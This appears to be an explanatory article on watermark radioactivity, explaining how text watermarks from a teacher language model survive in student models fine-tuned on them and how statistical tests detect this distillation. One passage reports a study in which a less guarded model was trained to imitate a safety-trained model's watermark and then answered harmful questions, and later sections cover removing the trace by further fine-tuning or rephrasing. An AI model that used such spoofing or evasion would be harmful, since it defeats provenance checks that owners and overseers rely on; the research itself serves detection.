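# Watermark radioactivity: detecting models fine-tuned on watermarked text

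## Tracing training data before 2024: marked images, watermarked text and membership tests

Watermark radioactivity is the faint statistical trace that watermarked text leaves in a language model trained on it. The watermark is a hidden bias in a model's choice of words, set by a secret key, and anyone who has the key can test for it. Researchers are interested in the trace because a model's owner may want to know whether somebody else trained another model on its outputs. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the owner can often detect such training when the outputs carried a watermark. They took the idea from earlier work on images and used two watermarks that other researchers had designed to recognise machine-written text.

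A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, from a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software draws the next token from those probabilities, and the process repeats. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a smaller collection of text, such as questions with good answers. Distillation is fine-tuning one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher.

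Developers distil because good training examples written by people are expensive. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a common and legitimate way for laboratories to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but adds that a competitor can use it to acquire another laboratory's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing so through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it linked to them mainly through IP addresses and request metadata. Such evidence can connect accounts to a company, but it can't establish what a finished model was trained on. Some developers also train on a teacher's outputs without knowing it, because the crowd workers they pay to write examples have used ChatGPT. Account records can't reveal this, so a test on the student model itself would be useful.

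### Marking images

Such a test existed for image classifiers by 2020. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) altered a set of images so that any classifier trained on them would carry an identifiable mark. The name comes from the radioactive markers used in medicine.

A classifier of this kind has two parts. A neural network turns each image into a list of d numbers, its features, and a final layer holds one weight vector per class. The classifier assigns an image to the class whose weight vector best matches the features. To mark a class, the owner picks a random direction u in feature space and changes the pixels of that class's images very slightly, so that their features shift along u. Training builds the class's weight vector from these features, so the vector tilts towards u. The classifier learns the mark because it helps tell that class from the others. An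 ordinary image watermark doesn't help with this, so the classifier does not learn it.

The owner, who knows u, then measures the angle between u and the weight vector. If the classifier never saw the marked images, u is a random direction relative to the weight vector, and the cosine of the angle follows a known distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The owner can therefore calculate the probability of an alignment at least this close occurring by chance, and can combine the results for all the classes into one figure. The features of a network trained from scratch are arranged differently from the old ones, so Sablayrolles and colleagues used unmarked images to fit a linear map between the two sets.

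They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 1% of the images marked, the probability of a chance alignment fell below 10⁻⁴, and the classifier's accuracy changed by no more than it does between ordinary training runs. The test was much weaker when they could see only the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answers, and not its weights. It then needed about 20% of the images to be marked. They also distilled a marked classifier by training a second network on its output probabilities. With 2% of the original images marked, the probability of a chance alignment in the second network was still below 10⁻³. These results assume that the trainer isn't looking for the mark. They acknowledge that someone who analysed the feature space would probably find it.

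### Two watermarks for text

Because text has no pixels to alter, a model's owner can mark it by influencing which word the model picks when several would do. Two groups had worked out ways to do this by early 2023.

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) split the vocabulary into a new green list and red list before each token. The software feeds a secret key and the k preceding tokens, called the window, into a hash function (k = 1 in the original version). The function returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number seeds a random number generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list and the rest on the red list. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws the next token as usual.

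Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies that token's sampling weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If a green token and a red token each start with a 50% probability, the green token's probability rises to 88%. If the red token starts at 99% and the green token at 1%, the red token still keeps about 93%. This is desirable, because "Obama" has to follow "Barack" whatever its colour. The watermark therefore appears mostly where several next tokens are plausible, and computer code or a recited passage carries little of it.

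To detect the watermark, the key holder needs the text and the key but not the model. The detector rebuilds the green list at each position and computes the score S, the number of green tokens among the N scored tokens. In unwatermarked text, written without knowledge of the key, each token is green with probability γ, so S follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and γ.

The other scheme came from OpenAI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, proposed to leave the model's probabilities alone and to replace the random draw with a choice that only looks random. An OpenAI engineer, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, built a working prototype. Here the window and the key generate a number R_v between 0 and 1 for every token v in the vocabulary. If p_v is the model's probability for v, the software picks the token with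 the highest value of

R_v^(1/p_v).

For example, suppose one candidate token has probability 0.8 and R = 0.5, and another has probability 0.2 and R = 0.9. The first scores 0.5^1.25, about 0.42, and the second scores 0.9^5, about 0.59. The less probable token is chosen here because its R is so high.

Over many keys, though, each token is chosen exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives the proof. If R_v is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln R_v follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, and −(ln R_v)/p_v follows an exponential distribution with rate p_v. Picking the highest R_v^(1/p_v) is the same as picking the lowest −(ln R_v)/p_v. The chance that one of several independent exponential variables is the lowest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.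 Since the probabilities sum to 1, token v is chosen with probability p_v.

The guarantee holds on average over keys, but a real system uses one key. With the key fixed, the same window always produces the same numbers, so the text can fall into loops. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that with k = 2, 34% of the three-token sequences in a passage were repeats, against 3% for the model without a watermark. A wider window fixes the repetition, but each edited word then disrupts the scores of more tokens after it. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that OpenAI's prototype used sequences of five tokens, which is k = 4.

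The detector for this scheme looks up the number R_t that belongs to each token actually present in the text and computes

S = −Σ ln(1 − R_t).

Without a watermark, the R_t are uniform, so each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and S follows a gamma distribution with shape N and scale 1. With a watermark, the chosen tokens tend to have high R_t, which makes S larger. The increase again depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing each token. The derivation by Fernandez and colleagues implies that a chosen token adds 1.5 to the score on average if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 2.9 if the model gave it probability 0.1. A token that the model was certain of adds 1 on average, the same as a token in unmarked text.

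### From score to p-value

Each score is converted to a p-value. For a text, this is the probability of a score at least this high if nobody used the key in writing it. For a student model, it is the probability of a score at least this high if the model never learned from text marked with the key. A tester who flags only results with p below 10⁻⁵ will wrongly flag about one in 100,000 unmarked texts, or about one in 100,000 models that never learned from text marked with the key.

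For the gamma distribution the p-value is Γ(N, s)/Γ(N), where s is the observed score and the numerator is the upper incomplete gamma function. For the binomial it is

P(S ≥ s) = I_γ(s, N − s + 1),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. Sander and colleagues compute the strict version, P(S > s) = I_γ(s + 1, N − s), which leaves out the case of a score exactly equal to s. With hundreds of thousands of tokens and a slight excess of green, the two differ by a few per cent at most. On short texts the gap is wider.

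Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead used the z-test, an approximation that treats the count as normally distributed. Their opening example is a text of 36 tokens with γ = 0.25, in which 28 tokens were green and 9 would be expected by chance. The z-test gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the exact binomial value is close to 5 × 10⁻¹¹, several hundred times larger. Both values are strong evidence of a watermark, but an error of that size matters when the evidence is weaker.

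Fernandez and colleagues measured how often the tests raised false alarms on 100,000 unwatermarked Wikipedia texts, using ten different keys for a total of a million trials. The z-test raised far more false alarms than its p-values implied. The exact formulas narrowed the gap but didn't close it, because some texts contained repetition. The binomial formula assumes independent tokens, but a repeated window produces the same green list, so a phrase that happens to be green counts as new evidence each time it recurs. One Wikipedia entry about a genus of insects, full of repeated formatting, got a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The researchers corrected for this with de-duplication, scoring each combination of window and next token only once. False alarms then matched the theory, except for a slight excess at k = 0, where the whole text uses a single green list.

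### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given piece of data was in a model's training set, without requiring the data to be marked. The usual evidence is the loss, since a model tends to predict text it was trained on better than comparable text it wasn't. Some versions train extra "shadow" models, some with the item and some without, to learn how the two groups differ.

Sablayrolles and colleagues objected that these methods give a verdict without a significance level and can confuse two datasets with similar statistics. Sander and colleagues point out a more basic difficulty for the owner of a language model. Membership inference works on specific pieces of text, so the owner has to feed the suspect model the very passages it may have trained on, and so has to have recorded everything its own model ever wrote. Aaronson had already considered such a database as an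 alternative to watermarking for recognising GPT's text, but worried about privacy, because it is hard to answer questions from the database without revealing how other people have used the model. A student model's developer may also have used anonymous accounts or resellers, in which case the owner has the right passages in the archive but can't tell which they are. A watermark test looks instead for a pattern fixed by the key, which is present even in marked text that the owner never kept.

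### Teaching a model the watermark on purpose

This works only if student models learn the watermark pattern from their training text, and Gu and colleagues showed that they can. They wanted models to write watermarked text without special software choosing the tokens, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave that software out. In one of their two methods, a watermarked teacher, Llama 2 7B, wrote 640,000 samples of 256 tokens each. The student started as a copy of the same model and was then trained only on those samples. They then had the student write 200-token passages and ran the ordinary watermark detector on each.

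| Watermark | Window k | Median p-value of the student's passages |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, γ = 0.25, δ = 2 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, γ = 0.25, δ = 2 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, γ = 0.25, δ = 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson's scheme | 3 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 4 | 0.3 |

An unmarked model scores 0.5. The window length matters a lot because the student has to learn a separate, unrelated green list for each window, and the number of possible windows multiplies with every token added. At k = 4, the setting of OpenAI's prototype, a 200-token passage from the student is barely distinguishable from unmarked text. More training helps. In the other method, where the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, training for five times as many steps on more data lowered the median for the green list with k = 2 from 0.1 to 0.012.

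Gu and colleagues trained a less guarded chat model to reproduce the watermark of a safety-trained one, then asked it harmful questions. It complied with 71% of them, while the safety-trained model had complied with none. Its harmful answers carried the safety-trained model's watermark, with a median detection p-value of 0.002, so text can carry a model's watermark without having come from that model. They also found that the ordinary detector no longer picked up the watermark in a student model that had learned it once they fine-tuned the student further on normal text.

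Every sample these student models trained on was watermarked. If a developer picks up some of another model's text by accident, it might make up only a few per cent of the training data, with the rest unmarked. Gu and colleagues did not try to establish whether so small a share would leave any trace in the model, or whether a test more sensitive than reading one passage at a time could find it.

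## The 2024 tests: scoring a model instead of a text

An ordinary watermark detector scores a text, but Sander and colleagues built tests that score a model. The tester, who holds the secret key, runs text through the student or prompts it, collects hundreds of thousands of its tokens, and computes a single p-value from all of them. A sample that large can reveal a trace too faint to detect in one 200-token passage.

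### The four settings

The tester's options depend partly on their access to the student. With open-model access, such as when the developer has published the weights, the tester can run any text through the student and read its logits. With closed-model access, as with most chatbots, the tester can only send prompts and read the replies.

The test also depends on the tester's records. In the supervised setting, the student's developer used an identifiable account, and the teacher's owner kept all the teacher's outputs to that account. In the unsupervised setting, the owner can't tell which of the teacher's outputs the developer obtained. Sander and colleagues consider this setting the most realistic. Their tests cover all four combinations of access and records, whereas membership inference works only with an open model and supervised data.

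The watermarked share ρ is the fraction of the student's fine-tuning data that came from the teacher. The degree of supervision d is the fraction of the tester's stored teacher outputs that the student trained on. Suppose a developer obtains 100,000 answers from the teacher and fine-tunes the student on 5,000 of them plus 45,000 examples from elsewhere. If the tester has all 100,000 answers on file, ρ is 10% and d is 5%. In the unsupervised setting, d is close to 0.

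In Sander and colleagues' definition of text radioactivity, a dataset is α-radioactive for a given test if the test can reject its null hypothesis with a p-value below α, and if the null hypothesis holds for every student that did not train on the dataset. Model radioactivity has the same definition, except that the null hypothesis must hold for every student that did not train on the teacher's outputs. A lower α means stronger radioactivity.

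For the green-list watermark, the null hypothesis is that the number of green tokens among the N scored tokens follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and γ. Sander and colleagues had to show that this holds for every student model that never learned from watermarked text. Otherwise, the test could give tiny p-values for those models too.

### Why the ordinary detector misses the trace

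The simplest test is to run the ordinary detector on the student's output. This test is weak because each window has its own unrelated green list, so the trace exists only at windows that appeared in the marked training text.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 2, there are 2.5 billion possible windows. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned on about 14 million tokens, which can contain at most 0.6% of these windows. Common windows recur often, so a student's own text contains windows from the fine-tuning data more often than this percentage implies. Still, many of its tokens follow windows that were not in that data, and these tokens carry no trace of the watermark.

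An invented example shows how this dilutes the signal. Suppose γ = 0.25 and the student picks a green token 35% of the time after windows from the marked training text and 25% of the time after all other windows. If one in five windows in its new text comes from the marked training text, 27% of all its tokens are green.

| Tokens scored | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | p-value |
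|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 270 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 27,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to N, but the chance variation in the count, √(Nγ(1 − γ)), grows only with the square root of N. The excess is 1.5 standard deviations at 1,000 tokens and 14.6 at 100,000. This is why Sander and colleagues score up to millions of tokens.

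The effect of an error in the test grows in the same way. Suppose a scoring flaw makes 25.5% of the tokens green for a student that was not trained on watermarked text. The p-value would be above 0.3 at 1,000 tokens, so nobody would notice the flaw, but it would fall to about 5 × 10⁻³¹ at a million tokens.

### Open model: reading mode

With an open model, the tester can feed the student the same windows at which the teacher applied the watermark. Sander and colleagues call this reading mode. For the green-list watermark, it works as follows.

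1. The tester takes watermarked text from the teacher. In the supervised setting this is the stored text that the student may have trained on. In the unsupervised setting it is new text, which the teacher writes with the same key and which resembles the suspected training data, such as English dialogues.
2. The tester runs the text through the student. At every position, the student computes probabilities for the next token from the tokens that really precede it.
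3. The tester notes the token that the student ranks as most likely at each position.
4. The tester rebuilds the green list from the key and the last k tokens of the input text, and adds 1 to the score if the student's predicted token is on it.
5. After leaving out the positions that the de-duplication rules exclude, the tester computes the p-value from the binomial distribution.

The score does not include the token that the teacher generated next. The watermark makes the teacher's tokens green unusually often, so counting them would only confirm that the text is watermarked.

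Reading mode also takes little compute, because the student makes a prediction at every position in one pass. Sander and colleagues processed a million tokens in about two hours on one GPU.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, used reading mode to check whether models had trained on test questions. They point out that the developer of a closed model can run reading mode without sharing the weights. The student and the teacher must split text into tokens in compatible ways, or the windows won't match. According to Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, when the tokenizers differ, the 2025 version scores only the positions where they agree.

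### Closed model: prompts and a filter

With a closed model, the student writes its own text, so the tester can only make useful windows more likely and ignore the rest.

1. The tester sends the student prompts that the teacher wrote. In the supervised setting these include the questions the student may have trained on, since its answers to them are likely to resemble the teacher's marked answers.
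2. The tester collects the answers, up to about a million tokens in all.
3. The tester checks each token's window against a filter, which is a set of windows that occur in the teacher's watermarked text. In the supervised setting the filter contains every window in the stored outputs. In the unsupervised setting it contains the windows in a new batch of watermarked text.
4. The tester scores only the tokens whose windows are in the filter and which pass the de-duplication rules, then computes the p-value as before.

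The invented example shows why discarding data can help. Out of 10,000 tokens, a perfect filter would keep the 2,000 that follow trained windows. Of these, 700 would be green, against 500 expected by chance. The p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻²³, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶ for all 10,000 tokens. The filter selects positions by their window, regardless of the colour of the token that follows, so it does not favour green tokens.

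Real filters are less exact, because a student does not learn the watermark at every window it was trained on. In one supervised test with ρ = 1%, Sander and colleagues scored 75,000 tokens and got a p-value of about 10⁻¹² with the filter and 10⁻⁸ without it. In another, with ρ = 10% and unmarked prompts, the supervised filter lowered the average only from 10⁻⁴·⁷ to 10⁻⁵·⁵. It helped more in the least favourable of the ten runs, lowering the p-value from about 0.01 to 0.0002.

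Even with these measures, the closed test is the weaker of the two. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, it flagged only 10 of 60 fine-tuned models at a threshold of 0.05, while reading mode gave strong results on the larger models.

### Two de-duplication rules

The first rule extends de-duplication, which watermark detectors usually apply within a single text, to the whole test. The tester scores each combination of window and next token only once, using a record of past combinations that Sander and colleagues call the tape. Even fairly rare phrases recur in a million tokens, so repetition is a bigger problem here than in a single passage.

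The second rule deals with copying, which can happen because the tester gives the student watermarked text to read. Sander and colleagues give the example of a teacher output containing "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." Let k = 2, and suppose "nice" is green after the window "weather is". At the first "weather is", an innocent student might predict "cold". At the second, it will probably predict "nice", which is green, but only because it is copying the teacher's previous sentence.

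The first rule doesn't catch this, because the student hasn't predicted "nice" after "weather is" before. The phrases it can copy contain more green tokens than expected by chance, so copying raises any student's score.

Under the second rule, a tester with an open model scores a window only the first time it occurs in the text the student is processing. With a closed model, the tester skips every token whose window also appears in the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks the student to repeat a sentence, an answer that does so consists of the teacher's own marked tokens, which the tester should not count.

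The rule skips the position regardless of what the student predicts there. If the tester skipped only the copied tokens, they would discard too many green tokens, and the green count among the rest would be too low.

*TextSeal* (2026), which presents a newer watermark and tests it on distilled reasoning models, uses the same approach. It scores each window only at its first occurrence within a text, and it counts each combination of window and predicted token once across texts.

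### Why the p-value is valid

Proposition 1 of the 2024 paper states that the score of a student never trained on the watermarked data follows a binomial distribution under two conditions. The scored combinations of window and token must all be different, and none may appear in the context from which the student produced the token.

The proof assumes that the hash function is ideal, so a student can learn about a window's green list only from its training data or its input. An innocent student's training data contained no text marked with the key, and the second condition rules out copying from the input. Each token the student produces is therefore green with probability γ. Because no combination enters the score twice, Sander and colleagues treat the results as independent, so the number of green tokens follows the binomial distribution. The same reasoning works for Aaronson's scheme, with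 the gamma distribution instead of the binomial.

The argument assumes that the teacher applied the watermark token by token. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, found that the argument fails for WaterMax, which has the model write several ordinary versions of each chunk of text and keeps the one with the most green tokens. This favours passages in which the natural next words are green, and an innocent student tends to predict those same words. On about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text, reading mode gave an innocent model a p-value of 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary green-list watermark.

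Another problem is that the probability γ is an average over all possible keys, while a tester has only one. The 2025 paper warns that a particular key may favour sequences that are common in the language. The share of green tokens in unmarked text can then shift, for instance from 0.5 to 0.505, which is enough to make the p-values of long texts unreliable.

Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 keys on 100 short unmarked texts and kept the one whose p-values were closest to uniform. Those texts contain only about 20,000 tokens, so the green share varies by about 0.35 percentage points by chance, and this step could easily miss a shift of half a percentage point. Their second check, on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, was much stricter.

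The most direct way to check a radioactivity test is to run it on a model that cannot have seen the watermark. Sander and colleagues did this with a student model fine-tuned only on unmarked instructions. They repeated the test with different keys and batches of text, scoring about a million tokens each time. If the test is valid, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5.

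| Access to the student | Mean p-value with both rules | Mean p-value with the first rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Closed | 0.42 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

Without the second rule, the closed test would have wrongly flagged a student model as trained on watermarked text, with apparent certainty. The effect is probably larger in the closed test because answers often restate the question.

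With both rules, the mean p-values are slightly below 0.5. Sander and colleagues suspect that some dependence remains between sequences shorter than the ones they de-duplicate. Chance could also explain this, since the mean of ten uniform p-values typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.09.

The check would have exposed a large bias, but a few dozen runs on one student are too few to confirm directly that only one innocent student in 100,000 gets a p-value below 10⁻⁵. For that, a tester has to rely on the mathematical argument and its assumptions about the hash function and the key.

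### What a positive result proves

If those assumptions hold, a very low p-value is strong evidence that the student learned from text marked with this key, but it doesn't show how the text got into the training data. The developer may have collected it deliberately, bought it from a supplier, or received it from crowd workers who used the teacher without saying so. The test gives the same result in each case, so it can't establish intent, who collected the text, or whether anyone breached the teacher's terms of use. An accuser needs other evidence to establish these, such as account records or contracts.

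A positive result doesn't prove that the teacher wrote the student's training text. Gu and colleagues trained a different model to write with a teacher's watermark, and a student trained on that model's text could also test positive.

The test also does not identify particular documents, even in the supervised setting. If the teacher's owner uses one key for everything, a student that trained on other marked outputs may favour green tokens at the same windows. To show text radioactivity for one dataset, the owner needs a key that marks only that dataset. Sander and colleagues used a separate key for each benchmark in their 2025 work on test questions.

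The p-value also depends on how many tokens the tester counts, so it can't be read as a measure of how much marked text the student trained on. In the invented example, the same student's p-value was 0.07 or 8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ depending only on that count.

The p-value isn't the probability that the student did not learn from marked text, although the 2025 paper describes it as an upper bound on that probability. Suppose one student in 1,000 has learned from marked text, and the test always detects it. With a threshold of 0.001, a tester who examines 1,000 students will flag the one that did and, on average, about one that didn't, so about half of the flags will be false. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, about one flag in 100 will be false.

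## What the 2024 experiments detected

Sander and colleagues tried their tests on student models trained the way many developers trained chat models at the time. A chat model wrote questions and answers, and a plain pre-trained model learned from them. The researchers varied the watermarked share of the training data and the tester's access to find out how much watermarked text each version of the test requires.

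### Training the students

The teacher was Meta's Llama 2 Chat 7B. Sander and colleagues repeatedly gave it an instruction and three worked examples, then asked for 20 more instructions with answers. After removing unfinished answers and near-duplicates, they had 100,000 pairs, or about 14 million tokens. They made one such dataset with the green-list watermark (k = 2, γ = 0.25, δ = 3) and one without it. About 100 tokens of the teacher's own watermarked text were enough to detect the watermark with a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

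They then mixed marked and unmarked pairs into six datasets of equal size, with the marked share ρ at 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100%, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama 1 7B on each for three passes. They chose Llama 1 because Meta had trained it on different data from Llama 2, the teacher's base model. Using the same base model for the student might have biased the results.

The watermark had little effect on the students' performance. Their average score on four benchmarks of factual questions, mathematics and programming stayed between 15.5% and 15.9%, against 15.7% before fine-tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the student scored 33.6% with unmarked data, 35.0% with half of it marked and 31.0% with all of it marked. Pierre Fernandez, one of the two lead authors, notes in his doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), that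 the scores do not consistently rise or fall with the share of watermarked data. Because only one student was trained on each dataset, a small loss when all the data is marked is hard to rule out, but a developer would probably not notice the watermark from the student's performance.

### Results by access and records

The 2024 experiments scored 225,000 predictions per run for an open model. For a closed model, the student wrote about 1.5 million tokens, of which 600,000 remained after filtering and de-duplication.

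| Tester's records | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (d = 100%) | p below 10⁻³⁰ at ρ = 1% | p below 10⁻¹⁰ at ρ = 1% |
| Unsupervised (d = 0) | p below 10⁻⁵ at ρ = 5%, and below 10⁻¹⁰ at ρ = 10% | p about 10⁻⁵ at ρ = 10% |

The supervised tests are so sensitive because the tester can run the training material through the model again. At ρ = 1%, about 1,000 of the 100,000 training pairs came from the watermarked dataset. The questions in those pairs yielded only 75,000 tokens, so the closed-model figure comes from a single run.

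In the unsupervised setting, the tester uses new text, which shares only some of its windows with the training data. The closed-model test is then barely strong enough at ρ = 10%. In a ten-run comparison with a filter built from new watermarked text, the average corresponded to a p-value just below 10⁻⁵, but the weakest run gave about 0.004. A tester using a threshold of 10⁻⁵ would have missed the student in that run.

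Access to the model matters more here than the number of tokens. With ρ = 10% and 250,000 tokens, the average result was a p-value of about 10⁻¹² for the open model and 10⁻³ for the closed one. The closed test also requires many queries. Sander and colleagues estimate around 10,000, assuming 100-token answers, although their discussion of limitations says about 1,000 are enough for a confident result. The filter and the choice of prompts are still worthwhile because, according to their conference slides, the ordinary detector hardly ever gives a p-value below 0.1 when the watermarked share is low.

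### Averages of log₁₀ p

Most of these figures are averages. Sander and colleagues usually ran each test ten times on different text and averaged the base-10 logarithms of the p-values. A log₁₀ p of −5 corresponds to a p-value of 10⁻⁵.

The average log₁₀ p-value is not itself a p-value, as Sander and colleagues acknowledge. Two runs with p-values of 10⁻⁹ and 0.1 average −5, although the second run alone is no evidence. Ten independent runs that average −5 are together far stronger evidence than one p-value of 10⁻⁵. The average is useful for comparing settings, but an accuser would have to report the p-value of an actual test.

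All ten runs also used the same student. Each fine-tuning took about eight hours on eight GPUs, and the experiments used only one student per setting. The spread between runs therefore shows how much the result depends on the text the tester scores, but not how much it would change if the developer retrained the student.

### Incomplete records

A teacher's owner may have stored everything it sent to a customer without knowing which part the customer used. One experiment simulated this for the student with ρ = 5% by running the open-model test on a mixture of the student's real training texts and new watermarked text from the teacher.

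| Degree of supervision d | Average log₁₀ p |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5.8 |
| 1% | −6.5 |
| 5% | −16.0 |
| 10% | below −30 |

At d = 1%, the owner's records add almost nothing, since the result of −6.5 is within the usual variation of the result at 0.1%. The records don't weaken detection either, because the unused answers still contain windows that also occur in the training data. At d = 10%, the records make a very large difference.

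### How the student learns

Sander and colleagues next changed one training setting at a time. They trained these students only on watermarked text, and the tester had an open model, no records and just 10,000 predictions. By default, they fully fine-tuned a 7B student on text from a 7B teacher, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and three passes over the data.

| Setting | Values | Average log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
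| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | −32.4, −49.6, −58.0 |
| Passes over the data | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −20.8, −29.2, −33.2, −34.8 |
| Method | Full fine-tuning, Q-LoRA | −32.4, −11.0 |
| Student size | 7B, 13B | −32.4, −33.2 |
| Teacher size | 7B, 13B, 65B | −32.4, −31.1, −31.7 |

The watermark trace is stronger when the student model fits its training text more closely. A higher learning rate strengthens the trace by making each update to the model larger. Extra passes over the text also strengthen it, because they repeat the same green tokens after the same windows, although the fourth pass adds little.

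Q-LoRA weakens the trace considerably. It freezes the original weights in compressed form and trains only small added matrices, so the student has less capacity to learn patterns in individual token choices. *FedAttr* (2026) reports a similar effect in federated fine-tuning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their texts. The average detection score was 11.8 when the added matrices had a rank, or inner width, of 16, and 16.1 at rank 128. Q-LoRA is popular because it needs much less memory, so a developer may weaken the trace unintentionally.

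The sizes of the two models hardly mattered. The result for the default setting is −32.4 in most of these comparisons and −33.2 in the one for passes, so a difference of about one means little. A larger teacher leaves no stronger trace, which makes sense because the key and the window determine the green list whatever the model's size.

### What else is in the training data

The strength of detection also depended on the unmarked part of the training data. When 10% of the data was watermarked (ρ = 10%), the average log₁₀ p was −15 if the other 90% was unmarked text from the same teacher. It was −32 if the other 90% came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people.

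Sander and colleagues suspect that human text shares fewer token sequences with the watermarked text than the teacher's unmarked text does. The teacher's unmarked text often repeats those sequences but follows them with tokens that show no preference for green, which probably weakens the preference the student learns. If so, the main experiment was a hard case for detection, because all of its unmarked data came from the same teacher. A developer who adds some of a chatbot's answers to a mostly human dataset might be easier to detect than the main results suggest. But Sander and colleagues made only one comparison with human data, and the two datasets differ in other ways.

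Increasing the share of watermarked documents raises the score sharply when the share is low. In *FedAttr*, the average score rose from 4.7 at a 5% share to 8.1 at 10% and 14.1 at 20%, but only to 15.8 at 30%.

### Window length

The experiments on window length used different material. Llama 2 7B continued the openings of English Wikipedia articles, with a watermark in every continuation, and Llama 1 7B was then trained on this text. The experiments tested both the green-list watermark and Aaronson's scheme by scoring 30,000 tokens generated by the trained Llama 1 7B.

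| Watermark | Window k | log₁₀ p of the training text (100 tokens) | log₁₀ p of the student (30,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1 | −8.6 | −43.7 |
| Green list | 2 | −6.4 | −10.2 |
| Green list | 4 | −6.7 | −1.4 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 1 | −7.7 | −47.2 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 2 | −7.6 | −18.4 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 4 | −7.1 | −2.8 |

The watermark is about as easy to detect in the training text with a window of k = 4 as with k = 2, but the student model shows almost no trace of it at k = 4. Each longer window recurs less often in the training text, so the student sees fewer examples of each green list.

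Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern in passages of 200 tokens. Here the tester scored 150 times as many tokens from a student trained only on marked text, but the evidence was still weak at k = 4, the setting OpenAI's prototype used. The average at k = 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, with wide variation between runs. A tester could score more tokens, as in the main experiment, but an owner who wants to detect distillation is better off with a short window, although this increases the risk of repetitive text.

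The experiments also covered MPAC, a watermark that hides a message of 8, 16 or 32 bits instead of a single yes-or-no mark. Before each token, the software uses the secret key and the window to divide the vocabulary into four sets and select one pair of bits from the message, then favours the set that stands for those two bits. The tester could recover bits of the message from the student's answers, with accuracy that rose with the watermarked share and fell with the length of the message. An owner who gave each customer a different message could in principle learn which customer's text the student had trained on.

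### Training data in an unknown language

A tester without records may not know what kind of text to use. Sander and colleagues took a student trained on watermarked English, prompted it with the openings of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and scored 250,000 tokens in each. The log₁₀ p was below −50 in English, −7.8 in French, −5.7 in Spanish, −4.0 in German and −2.1 in Catalan. Text in other languages shares few windows with the English training data, so a tester who tried only Catalan would have found weak evidence.

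Their remedy is to test several languages and combine the p-values by Fisher's method. With m independent tests, the tester computes

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

If the student never learned from watermarked text, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which gives a single p-value for all the tests. The combined p-value here was below 10⁻⁵⁰. Without English, the other four results would combine to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

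Fisher's method works well when several tests each provide some evidence, but it weakens strong evidence that comes from only one test. If one language gives a p-value of 10⁻⁸ and nine others give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0003. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which is also a valid correction, gives 10⁻⁷. A tester should choose between the two methods before seeing the results.

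### Further training on human text

A developer who knows about the watermark might try to remove its trace. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned the ρ = 10% student a second time, on human conversations from OpenAssistant, with the same training settings. The average log₁₀ p rose from −15 to −8. The second training removed much of the evidence, but the result was still far below a threshold of p = 10⁻⁵.

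Gu and colleagues had reported that the ordinary detector no longer found the watermark after further fine-tuning. That is compatible with the finding here because reading mode is much more sensitive. This test also used an open model. A closed-model test starts with a weaker signal, so a smaller drop in signal would make it fail.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* mentions two other defences that it does not test. A developer could rephrase the watermarked text before training on it, or use differentially private training, which limits how much the model can learn from any single example. The paper expects both to weaken the trace, but suggests that a tester with enough data might still find it. In his thesis, Fernandez acknowledges that a skilled attacker may be able to remove it.

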